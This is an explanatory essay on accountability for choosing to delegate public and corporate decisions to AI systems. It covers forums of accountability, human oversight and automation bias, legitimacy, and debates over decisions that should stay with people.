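# Accountability for the Choice to Delegate Decisions to AI Systems

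## What is the choice to delegate, and what does it mean to answer for it?

Public agencies and companies use AI systems to decide, or help decide, who receives a welfare benefit, who gets a loan and which job applicants reach an interview. The choice to delegate comes before such a system handles its first case, when an organisation or a person decides to let it make, or heavily shape, a whole class of decisions or actions. Being accountable for this choice means owing someone an explanation and a defence of it.

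Most arguments about these systems are about whether a score was accurate, whether error rates differ between groups, or whether anyone can explain a refusal. These are questions of output accountability, which means answering for what a system produces in particular cases. Output accountability doesn't settle whether the organisation was right to hand the decisions over, which the legal scholar Lorna McGregor treats as a separate matter for accountability. Deborah Johnson, an ethicist at the University of Virginia, objects more generally that discussion of "algorithmic accountability" has focused on algorithms and their opacity. She argues that this reflects too narrow an idea of accountability, which she regards as a social practice among people and institutions.

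### Accountability needs a forum

Much AI research borrows its definition of accountability from a public administration paper, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which was written to establish whether the institutions of the European Union answer to anyone. Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

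A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a professional tribunal, and sometimes a single superior or journalist. Consequences range from fines and criminal penalties to a minister's resignation or bad publicity. Some forums can also block or amend a decision. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without having the power to punish. But he insists that consequences must be possible; otherwise the actor is only supplying information. An agency that posts a description of its software online has been transparent, but by this definition it has not yet accounted to anyone, because no particular body has examined the description and questioned the agency about it.

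The software cannot take the agency's place as the actor that answers to the forum. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) experiments with treating a language model's stated reasons as an account that auditors can examine, but it calls the model a "proxy actor" because an AI system lacks the legal personhood to be a real one.

An agency's critics would rather question it before anyone loses a benefit. Although Bovens classes accountability as retrospective, meaning that it follows the conduct, he notes that a parliamentary committee may require ministers to justify their position before they leave for negotiations in Brussels, and to change it if the justification fails. In any case, the conduct at issue here is the choice to delegate, so a forum has something to examine once an agency has decided to buy a system, even if the system has not yet handled a case.

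### Delegation and the work around it

*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) defines automated decision-making as delegation. A human, who is capable of accountability, passes a subordinate task of thinking or deciding to a computing system that humans designed. The person keeps full responsibility in the ideal case, where the system serves their goal exactly as intended and they understand how relying on it affects their own beliefs.

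They think the ideal rarely occurs. In one example, a human-resources employee rates job candidates with software that scans CVs. Nobody has trained her properly in its limits, her managers encourage her to use it for everything, and she has no time to do otherwise. She can truthfully explain why she relied on the rating, but her explanation will be poor because she does not know that the software is unsuited to the post. Staff who lose a promotion this way may be entitled to an explanation of the software's output from her department, but her boss does not owe them one for choosing to impose the tool.

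Loi and Spielkamp also do not limit the problem to full automation. Software that only calculates risk scores for a criminal court may deserve more attention than software that translates company news with no human involvement. The choice to delegate therefore includes letting a system "heavily shape" decisions that a person formally makes.

Four activities tend to blur together in discussions of such systems, and different people usually carry them out:

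- **Building a system.** Developers collect data, train a model and test it.
- **Choosing to use it.** Managers define a problem, settle on the system as the answer to it, and buy or commission it.
- **Using it in one case.** A caseworker, or the software acting alone, applies it to one person's claim.
- **Reviewing its output.** An auditor, a tribunal or the organisation itself examines what came out.

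The division roughly follows *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021), which splits the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. Cobbe, Lee and Singh added commissioning and investigation because earlier accounts of machine learning focused on the model and missed many of the human decisions around it.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the main parties under the EU's AI Act. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A city that writes its own benefits software can be both. When a vendor supplies the software, the deployer is the party that chose to delegate, even if the vendor did all the engineering.

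An organisation should keep records of its choice to delegate. Cobbe and colleagues suggest recording what the system is for, why the organisation needs it and which existing process it will replace, and keeping board minutes and consultants' reports about it. Such records are often missing, and one reason they give is "unwitting opacity", where the people responsible never think to write these things down. There may also have been no explicit decision to record. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) describes how a recommendation can become operational by default. For example, a manager may introduce a score as a hint for busy staff, who a year later follow it in nearly every case. The agency has then delegated the decision without anyone having approved the delegation.

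### Three forms of automation

What an organisation hands over depends on the kind of system. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes three kinds.

**Coding existing rules** means writing software to apply criteria that people have already settled, which doesn't require machine learning. A benefits agency might program its published eligibility rules, or an employer might automatically reject applicants who lack a required qualification. This improves consistency because the program applies the same rule every time. But programmers can make mistakes when they translate the rules into code, and where the written policy is vague they have to decide what it means, which makes them policy-makers without a mandate. Flawed software can also do great harm without using any learned rules.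 Over about twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud on the evidence of a faulty computer system.

**Imitating human judgement.** Some decisions depend on people's habits of judgement rather than a written rule. A school that wants to automate essay marking can train a model on teachers' past marks so that it marks new essays similarly. This may reduce differences between teachers. It can also preserve the teachers' faults while making them look objective, or produce similar marks for different reasons. For example, a model that rewards sophisticated vocabulary may agree with teachers fairly often, because good writers tend to use it, without checking whether the essay is logical or true.

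**Learning new rules from data** means that the organisation picks a measurable outcome, the target, and has a computer find which facts about people predict it. Using these predictions to make decisions about people is called predictive optimization. Staff in a traditional admissions office debate applicants' achievements, character and special circumstances. An office using predictive optimization instead trains a model on past students, predicts each applicant's college grades and admits those with the highest predictions. People still deliberate, but mostly about which target to choose.

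A serious argument for that last form is that an organisation can measure predictive accuracy and must state a goal it might otherwise have left vague. The chapter cites work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on housing assistance in the United States, where authorities ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rents and rarely explained why. Naming a target would have required them to say what they wanted. But a single target represents several aims poorly, as when grades are used to stand for everything a college looks for.

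An agency must therefore explain different things depending on how it automates a decision. If it codes an existing rule, it can point to whoever made the rule, but it must answer for how it translated the rule into code and for the loss of exceptions. If it uses a system that imitates its staff, it must explain why their past judgements deserve copying. If it uses predictive optimization, it has created a new rule and must defend both the rule and its automation.

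### Discretion, and people in and on the loop

Discretion is a decision-maker's freedom to weigh the circumstances of a case that no rule settled in advance. Institutions limit it for good reasons. When officials judge as they see fit, two people in the same position can get different answers, and nobody can plan around a standard that varies from one official to another. Rules prevent much of this, and software enforces rules more strictly than any supervisor could.

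Discretion is useful when a case arises that the rule-makers did not foresee. Barocas and colleagues retell an example from an automated system that determined whether ill people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. One field asked about foot problems, and an assessor who visited an amputee recorded none. The assessor's presence made no difference because the form had no place for the amputation. Whoever designs or buys such a system decides how much discretion will remain in every later case.

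Organisations often respond by promising human oversight, meaning that a person reviews the system's individual outputs or can override them. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list three arrangements, and *Human oversight of AI systems*, a guide from the Polish legal portal In Principle, explains how they differ. With a human *in* the loop, the process cannot finish without a person's active involvement. A benefits agency, for example, would send no refusal until a caseworker had consciously decided to confirm it. With a human *on* the loop, a person only monitors the system as it runs, so the agency's refusals would go out automatically while a supervisor watched for problems. A human *in command* decides when and how to use the system, and the choice to delegate belongs at that level.

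An organisation that has a person review an AI system's output has still delegated the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if staff accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process amounts to an automated one. It cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. EDPS therefore advises deployers to presume that a process is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and it warns against treating oversight as a safety net that justifies deploying a defective system. The organisation has to defend its use of a reviewer as part of its choice to delegate.

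### One refused claim, two reviews

Suppose a benefits agency's system refuses a woman's claim for housing support. An outside body could ask the agency two different sets of questions.

| Review of the output | Review of the choice |
|---|---|
| Was this refusal correct, on her facts and under the rules? | Why automate refusals at all, when the agency could automate only approvals? |
| Was it biased? Would a similar claimant from another group have got the same answer? | Compared with what: the present caseworkers, more caseworkers, a simpler form? |
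| Did she get an explanation, and does it match what actually drove the refusal? | Who approved the system, on what evidence, and could they have said no? |
| Can she get the refusal overturned? | What way back is there, for claimants and for the agency, if the system works badly? |

The questions on the left are already hard to answer. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out that a system built on a language model might attribute a refusal to factors that did not decide it, or cite evidence that is not in the file. Reviewers would have to check its citations against the record and test how it behaves in similar cases. But these questions and checks all concern a refusal that has already been made.

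The right-hand questions can be asked before there is any claimant, and the claim file will not contain the answers. Answering them requires knowing which alternatives the agency considered and on what terms someone approved the system. According to *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, the approver must see the relevant uncertainty and have a real opportunity to alter, limit or refuse the plan, so a signature alone would not be enough. Courts have some experience with questions of this type. Cobbe and colleagues explain that in English judicial review, judges generally ask whether a public body followed a proper process rather than whether the outcome was right.

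An agency can pass the left-hand review and fail the right-hand one. Its refusals could be accurate, even-handed between groups and honestly explained, even though no one with authority approved the system, nobody considered automating approvals alone and leaving refusals to staff, and the agency has since dismissed the caseworkers it would need to go back. This puts in doubt what Barocas and colleagues call legitimacy, which is whether using a system for a given purpose is justifiable at all, apart from how well it performs. They observe that firms can relatively easily equalise results between demographic groups without resolving that doubt. For example, making facial analysis work equally well on every face does not address the objection that it is a tool of oppression.

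A sound choice to delegate can also lead to a wrong decision. An agency may have compared its system fairly with its caseworkers, won approval from a minister who could have refused, and kept enough staff to take the work back. Then the system matches the woman's name to a stranger's income and turns her down. The agency must correct this error, but it does not show that the choice to delegate was wrong, any more than one bad decision by a caseworker shows that the agency should never have hired people.

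Output reviews provide evidence about the choice to delegate, and a sceptic could argue that the separation is artificial because enough of them would amount to a verdict on that choice. A long run of wrong refusals does count against the choice, and an agency that ignores it loses its defence for carrying on. But even a perfect record could not establish that anyone had the authority to automate refusals, or that a less drastic change would have served claimants worse. An agency that keeps its caseworkers has also made a choice, and must answer for it if they are slow or erratic. How fully an organisation should answer for its choice depends on the stakes. Barocas and colleagues are fairly relaxed about banks that use statistical models to spot credit card fraud, where the bank bears most of the loss from a mistake. When an agency wrongly refuses a claim for housing support, the claimant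 bears the loss.

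## Why is checking a system's outputs not enough?

Critics give five reasons why an agency should defend its choice to delegate decisions to an AI system, even if its refusals are accurate, fair and well explained. Some reasons are stronger than others, and several apply better to public bodies than to companies.

### The institution changes before anyone reviews it

McGregor (2018) argues in *Accountability for Governance Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that a public body changes how it governs when it builds an AI system into its work. Established ways of working carry standards of fairness, so a public body that abandoned an established way of working for any other reason would have to justify the change in public. When the change comes as software, people tend to treat it as a technical upgrade and may not notice how governance has changed.

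Her main example is discretion. An official deciding on parole for someone convicted of a serious crime may be free to disregard a high risk score. But she will probably have to explain why she did, and she knows what could follow if the prisoner reoffends. In other arrangements, the software decides and a person reviews its decisions. If the reviewer's job is only to catch clear unfairness or discrimination, he can't weigh the facts afresh. Both arrangements keep a human involved, but that person is likely to use less discretion than before.

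Scrutiny also comes too late. McGregor uses the term "points of friction" for occasions when outsiders can test an institution's assumptions and propose alternatives. At present these usually arise after the institution has decided to use the technology, when the only questions left are how it should work and how to limit the harm.

McGregor asserts the comparison with non-technical change without documenting it, and public offices do reorganise casework without any hearing. She accepts that some systems leave an institution's methods unchanged, or even restore better ones. For example, software that takes over routine paperwork could give nurses more time with patients. She answers that such software only assists staff, and that hospitals may later employ fewer nurses as more tasks become automatable. Her argument is therefore strongest where a system changes how officials judge people's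 cases, and weak where it only handles paperwork.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that bureaucracies can use AI legitimately if named officials remain responsible for everything. It adds that these officials must have room for discretion as well as a reason to fear punishment. Whether they still have that room depends on how the agency introduced the system, so a forum would have to examine the choice to delegate even if named officials remain responsible.

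The philosopher Himmelreich objects more fundamentally that AI raises no new question of legitimacy, because institutions use it inside systems that already coerce people. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, reply that a new question arises when someone new gains power over people or an existing decision-maker's power changes, regardless of the amount of coercion. When American courts adopted COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, its developer Northpointe gained influence over detention that had belonged to the state. Yet Stone and Mittelstadt assume that already legitimate powers need no fresh defence. A lender or employer acting within existing law may therefore need little further justification, which limits how far the argument applies to the private sector.

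### Fairness comes second

Barocas and colleagues argue in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that people should ask whether to use a system at all before asking whether it treats groups equally. If an institution is fundamentally unjust, arguing about how it distributes its decisions at best wastes time and at worst helps the institution look respectable. They add that critics often attack a system for bias because that case is easier to make, which can backfire once the firm removes the bias.

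Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm used in American health care to choose patients for extra care underestimated how much Black patients would benefit. Its developers had made it predict the cost of treatment, and Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients because of disparities in the care they sought and received. Barocas and colleagues point out that the health system may have wanted to cut costs. If so, the target matched the goal, and the problem was the goal itself rather than, as people usually say, a badly chosen target that the developers could replace. An audit of the outputs can reveal the disparity, but someone has to ask the organisation what its goal was.

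Barocas and colleagues argue that hiring, lending and admissions rarely depend on one person's private judgement. Organisations surround these decisions with rules, stated reasons and appeals because individuals are inscrutable, and software often replaces those protections along with the individual. This is their reply to defenders of automation, who sometimes say that human minds are black boxes too, and often more biased ones, so it's unfair to ask of software what nobody asks of a caseworker. The reply depends on the protections having existed, since an agency that never gave reasons or heard appeals has less to lose by automating. Barocas and colleagues themselves concede that bureaucracies can be as capricious as individuals and more dehumanising.

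It is also hard to settle whether a use is legitimate before considering how well the system performs, because legitimacy can depend on performance. Barocas and colleagues themselves ask how accurate a child-protection model must be before anyone may legitimately use it. Their weaker claim, that fairness alone doesn't make a use legitimate, is easier to defend.

### A true explanation can describe a bad reason

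Much work on accountable AI tries to explain why a system produced a particular output. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that this is the wrong kind of reason to look for. Philosophers distinguish a motivating reason, which moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. In the paper's example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it. His wish to be tested explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

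Automated explanations often don't explain how a system reached its decision. A popular method called LIME takes one decision by a complex model, such as refusing an applicant a loan, and builds a simple linear model that gives the same answer for that applicant. The bank can then report the simple model's weights as its reasons. But a linear model can closely match a complex one only for cases near the one it was built for, so the weights may not fit another applicant, and they don't show how the complex model works.

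Even a perfect explanation of how a system reached a decision would not show that the decision was justified. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent formula for ranking patients who need a donated organ. It weighs all the proper factors correctly but also marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. Nobody should accept this formula, even though everybody can see how it works.

Transparency was still useful in that example because it exposed the sports-car rule. A hospital that offered only a justification could have left the rule out, so explanations remain useful for checking justifications. Babic and colleagues admit that an organisation could use justifications merely to placate people, but they argue that a stated reason at least gives others something to challenge.

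Their account also does not address the choice to delegate. They mainly want organisations to justify how a system distributes benefits and harms, or the process it uses to do so. An agency might have good reasons for ranking claimants by need and still have no defence for handing the ranking to a vendor's software.

### A person in the loop does not fill the gap

Governments have often responded to worries about automated decisions by requiring human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, and found three approaches to oversight.

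| What the policy does | Number | Example | Weakness, according to Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation | A token human step can take a decision outside the rule |
| Stresses human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive, under which a human makes the final decision in high-impact cases | People tend to override systems at the wrong times |
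| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No policy defines "meaningful", and explanations and training don't reliably help |

Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms. Police in London who worked with live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often departed from risk scores, but frequently to detain people the tool had recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. Training reduces but does not eliminate automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. But a study of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of its errors.

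Staff struggle to catch a system's mistakes partly because doing so is harder than making the predictions. An agency usually buys a system because it predicts better than the agency's staff, and then asks the same staff to check it. Green worries more that a promise of oversight makes legislators comfortable with a system they would otherwise reject, while frontline operators take the blame for its failures.

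Most of this research predates current AI models, but newer studies are not much more encouraging. EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission research group, asked human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were just as likely to follow a system that wasn't designed to be fair as one that was.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and a model together could outperform the model alone. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 online participants answered questions on factual knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. On the test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Using each side's stated confidence to decide whose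 answer to accept raised accuracy only to 69.3%. A gain of about nine percentage points was possible, because people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. The method missed nearly all of that gain because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

The researchers also took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed participants its two most likely answers, with explanations. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. Where the model was wrong, their improvement was not statistically significant. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which presents two studies of oversight methods, also finds that it is difficult to give useful help to human judges who know that an AI is usually right.

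Paid participants answering test questions are a poor stand-in for a benefits officer, who may know things about a claimant that the system doesn't. The participants also weren't always worse than the model, since their majority answer did slightly better on one of the deception tests in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. But the results undercut the assumption that a person who can override a system will notice when to do so.

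People may also get worse at oversight the more they do it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who supervise AI agents, which act over many steps with little direction, tire of approving repeated requests, stop reading them closely, and lose skills they no longer use. Some of the evidence is self-reported, and sceptics expect people to adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while trying to follow a long plan.

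The best objection to this argument is that organisations could make oversight work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the system's, planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them, and having staff regularly do the work unaided. Green also thinks some improvement is likely. But each of these measures takes time and money, and an agency must plan for them before it launches a system. The agency then has to give evidence that its oversight works when it defends its choice to delegate, as Green proposes, and can no longer use oversight as a reason to skip that defence.

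### Some effects never appear in an output

Reviews of outputs examine decisions about claimants and can miss effects on the organisation. In McGregor's example of predictive policing, officers who follow instructions on a tablet may talk less to residents and rely less on their own experience, which could damage trust in the police however well the software works. A force with a shrinking budget may also cut other work to pay for the technology. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an organisation can end up with nobody who understands the work well enough to oversee the system.

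*The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) uses an economic model of workers who also vote to show that a loss of understanding can have effects beyond the organisation. At a port, for example, specialists handle customs or load ships, while coordinators work out how inspections, berths and inland transport fit together. Because each worker's knowledge is limited, specialists know one field deeply and coordinators know several. Many public policies, such as a port expansion, involve several fields, and coordinators judge these policies better on average. When voters judge policies better, rival candidates put more effort into designing good ones. Employers pay workers for what their knowledge adds to production but not for this benefit to elections.

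Suppose a firm in this model acquires a limited amount of AI capacity. Jobs differ in breadth, *r*, the number of fields they draw on. If one unit of work at breadth *r* takes *ℓᵣ* units of human labour or *aᵣ* units of AI capacity, each unit of capacity frees *ρᵣ = ℓᵣ / aᵣ* units of labour. The firm cuts its costs most by using AI where *ρᵣ* is highest, and displaced workers move into the remaining jobs. Voters' average understanding rises if AI takes over specialist work, because a larger share of people end up coordinating, and falls if AI takes over coordination, because more people end up in narrow jobs.

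The firm's cheapest option can therefore be worse for society. If a unit of AI capacity frees either 100 hours of specialist work or 101 hours of coordination, the firm automates coordination to gain the extra hour. As this advantage gets smaller, society gets less extra output from the firm's choice, but the damage to voters' understanding does not shrink. Bonomi proves that if the advantage is small enough, automating specialist work produces higher welfare, at least for policies that benefit everyone equally.

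The proof doesn't cover cases where automating coordination saves much more labour, and in those cases the extra output might be worth the loss. Bonomi's survey evidence shows a correlation between people's jobs and what they know about policy, but not that the jobs cause the knowledge. A single employer also has almost no effect on any election, as Bonomi acknowledges, which is why market prices don't reflect the loss. The model is therefore a better argument for public policy on automation than for holding one firm to account.

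### When good outcomes are enough

The strongest reply to these arguments is that if people end up better off, the choice to delegate needs no separate defence. For example, Babic and colleagues note that scientists still don't fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, yet people trust it and doctors are right to use it. A careful supporter of this view would count every effect as an outcome, including weaker discretion, lost skills and less informed voters. Tablet policing and the automated port would then involve harms to weigh against benefits, and no objection of principle would remain.

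In many cases this is right. It largely answers the argument about hidden effects, which shows only that organisations should measure more than accuracy. It also works where an organisation already has the authority to decide and everyone agrees on what a good result is, as when a bank blocks a stolen card. Good ends can sometimes excuse the use of illegitimate power. Stone and Mittelstadt cite apartheid South Africa, whose government was illegitimate but could still permissibly enforce the law against murder.

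This reply has a timing problem, however, because an agency has no outcomes to point to when it signs a contract. Babic and colleagues explain that people trust new medicines largely because of clinical trials and regulators, and these act before a drug reaches the market. An agency that wants to rely on good outcomes likewise needs evidence of the likely outcomes, and a forum to judge that evidence before claimants depend on the system.

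People also disagree about which outcomes are good. A tool that predicts reoffending will flag some people who would not have reoffended and miss others who do. For a given tool, reducing one kind of error generally means accepting more of the other. Reasonable people can look at the same figures and disagree about the right balance because they have different views about what prison does to people and what communities can bear. Whoever sets the balance is making policy, and the tool's results can't show whether that person should be the one making it.

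Stone and Mittelstadt base their case on this question of authority, separating who may hold power from how they should use it and for what ends. Suppose you are much better with money than a friend who spends impulsively. You would make better decisions about her savings, but that doesn't entitle you to make them. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern how someone uses power, so they can't establish who should have it. Stone and Mittelstadt criticise Barocas and colleagues, among others, for blurring this distinction.

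The example is more convincing about friends than about public agencies. Your friend's savings belong to her, whereas a housing agency already has legal authority to decide claims. By Stone and Mittelstadt's own assumption, the agency needs no new authority to keep deciding them. Their objection applies when automation gives power to someone new, such as a vendor whose engineers decide what counts as need, or when it substantially changes what the agency can do to claimants. In those cases, good outcomes justify only part of the choice to delegate.

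Stone and Mittelstadt consider several ways to authorise such power. Public approval is an unreliable guide, since Volkswagen and Enron were well regarded until their misconduct came out. Consent requires people to know what they are agreeing to and to have a reasonable alternative, which a defendant facing a risk score lacks. Reasons that no reasonable person could reject may settle basic constitutional questions, but they seldom settle details such as an acceptable error rate. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation, which would give citizens equal influence over these decisions. They claim only that it would distribute power more equally, not that it would improve the systems' results.

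## Which decisions should not be handed to an AI system at all?

Some critics of automation think people should always keep certain decisions, even if an AI system would decide well and the public has approved its use. They argue that such a decision requires discretion about an individual, that it uses force or causes permanent harm, that the person affected deserves reasons from someone who can answer for those reasons, or that using AI for it is wrong however accurate the system is.

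### Discretion about an individual

Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argues that agencies should not automate decisions that call for standards rather than rules. In law, a rule fixes the outcome in advance, as a speed limit of fifty miles an hour does, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves someone to judge the circumstances afterwards. Programmers settle in advance what their software will do with each set of facts, so an agency that automates a standard turns it into a rule. Agencies often do this because rules are cheaper to run. Citron looks for signs in the law itself that a decision calls for a standard, such as a statute saying that an official "may" act, a right to plead extenuating circumstances, or vague terms that make the official weigh conflicting values.

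She considers the objection that officials will use their discretion to indulge their prejudices. She proposes that software list the relevant factors and that officials be required to record their reasons and the weight they gave each factor.

Her premise about software holds less well today. *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* shares it, predicting that most attempts to rewrite legal rules as code will fail because code removes the flexibility of legal language. But a language model can respond to facts that no programmer foresaw. Nevada planned to have a generative AI tool read the transcripts and evidence from unemployment hearings and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify each claim, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). Such a tool can take an unusual circumstance into account even if no form has a box for it, though it might handle the circumstance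 badly.

Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgment can properly serve individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. Geddes (2022) similarly objects in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that judges who use predictive algorithms rely on patterns across a population, when the law commits them to evaluating an individual. More accurate predictions would not answer this objection, because they would still be based on other people's cases.

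However, officials also generalise. A caseworker who doubts a story because she has heard it many times is drawing on past cases, and if she ignored past cases entirely, she would treat similar claimants differently. The argument from individual justice is therefore more persuasive for decisions about what someone did or deserves than for forecasts of what they will do, since nobody can forecast without generalising.

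### Force, permanent harm and reasons

An agency can later grant a permit it wrongly refused, but it can't give back a year in prison, so many people conclude that a machine should never order imprisonment. Permanent harm is also a reason to want fewer mistakes, whoever makes them. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites research on domestic violence cases estimating that machine-led release decisions could cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20% to 10%. He notes that other researchers doubt whether anyone can predict violence by a particular person. But if the estimate is right, more people would be victims of reoffending if judges kept these decisions. A rule against machines making any coercive decision would also cover speeding fines, and few drivers would insist that an official deliberate over each one.

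A person who loses a benefit can reasonably want to hear the reasons from someone who believes them, can be questioned about them, and will face consequences if they are bad. Under Nevada's plan, a human referee reviews each AI recommendation and signs the ruling. But the plan is meant to cut this work from three hours to five minutes, so the referee would be accountable for reasons she had barely had time to consider.

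The legal scholar Cary Coglianese doubts that governments generally owe people reasons for their decisions. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he endorses Huq's observation that police stop people in the street, and courts decline to hear appeals, without explaining why. Although these examples show that governments don't always give reasons, someone refused housing support may still be owed them.

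Some uses are wrong even when the system is accurate. Green argues that governments should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, even with human oversight. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, recall the protests over a study that used AI to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs. Greater accuracy would make that software more dangerous. But a government that paid clerks to guess its citizens' sexuality would also wrong them, so the objection is to the purpose, whether people or machines carry it out. Automation still matters because it makes some abuses feasible, such as watching everyone, which no police force could hire enough officers to do.

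### The non-delegable core

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these grounds in a theory of "digital statecraft", its term for governing digital systems and governing with them. The paper defines a "non-delegable core" of public decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. The theory requires a person to take part in making these decisions, not just to supervise from a distance or review the output afterwards.

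One argument against delegating some decisions to AI systems is that accountability requires that citizens can trace public authority back to themselves through an unbroken chain. If that chain ends in software, it does not lead to anyone who can answer for the decision.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers lack compassion and wisdom and so should never make certain decisions. Engin and colleagues take no position on how well AI systems can judge, so better systems would not refute their argument. They expect better systems to make the problem worse, because officials find it harder to second-guess a system that is usually right.

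They answer three objections:

- **People wrote the framework that the system applies.** They reply that these decisions arise where nobody could specify the answer beforehand.
- **A second AI system could check the first.** This lengthens the chain of authority without ending it in a person.
- **A good system can be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and challenge.** They accept this, but say that it improves the decisions without settling who answers for them.

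The theory also covers patterns across many decisions. Removing one post from a social network rarely threatens anyone's rights, but millions of removals can narrow public discussion. For these cases, Engin and colleagues want an institution that continuously monitors the pattern and can correct it, instead of a person taking part in every decision.

Engin and colleagues' argument is weakest where it moves from answering for a decision to being present when it is made. They describe an older system in which a minister was personally responsible for every decision made under her authority. She never saw most of those decisions. If she could answer for thousands of caseworkers, she could arguably answer for software she had approved. Engin and colleagues could reply that the department could also discipline each caseworker. That is a good reason to keep answerable people close to the work,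 but it does not show that they must decide every case.

The core may also be too large. Engin and colleagues leave its exact boundary in areas such as welfare and immigration to later research, yet they count an individual welfare determination as an example of a decision within it. Under their theory, software might not be allowed to calculate a pension in a country that treats social security as a fundamental right.

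### Doubts about a right to a human decision

European data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Huq asks what could justify such a right against the state. People design and train every system, so the right is meaningful only if it requires a person to step in after the machine has classified someone. Huq finds that a general right is not supported by concerns about accuracy, the individual's wish to take part and give reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, or wider social effects.

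On accuracy, he points out that American courts ask whether a procedure keeps errors acceptably low across many cases, and machines often make fewer errors. On dignity, he suggests that a hurried official who judges a claimant in person may humiliate her more than a machine would. Insisting that people decide can also lead to worse results. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using an effective model for finding defective water pipes, and the people who took over found far fewer.

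Huq would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that respects due process, privacy and equality. He also describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost housing assistance because of an erroneous automated background check, until one conscientious person looked into it. A better machine might have avoided the error, but she needed a person to correct it once it had happened.

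In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right "has failed on all counts", from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity. He proposes involving people before, after and above the loop, which could include involving them in the choice to delegate.

Even Huq would keep machines from making decisions where no measurable quantity captures what the agency wants to know, and decisions that require moral judgment. He calls these technical constraints. If machines should not make moral decisions because they are bad at them, this limit may lapse as machines improve. Coglianese expects that kind of progress, and thinks people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions. If Huq instead believes that moral decisions belong to people however good machines become, his limit is one of principle rather than a technical constraint.

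Better AI would weaken the proposed limits to different degrees:

| Ground | What better AI could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | A system could weigh facts that nobody foresaw | Whether anyone authorised it to weigh them |
| Individual justice | Predictions could use more detail about each person | They would still generalise from other people |
| Force and permanent harm | Fewer people would suffer mistakes | Who may use force, and who answers for it |
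| Answerable reasons | The stated reasons could be clearer and truer | Nobody could hold the system responsible |
| Wrong purpose | Nothing, and accuracy may increase the harm | The whole objection |

### What people are willing to delegate

A right can gain legal recognition without a philosophical proof. Shany (2023) examines the right to a human decision in light of how new human rights have won acceptance in the past. The ways they have done so include moral claims, analysis of the problem and broad political support, so public attitudes can affect whether lawmakers adopt such a right.

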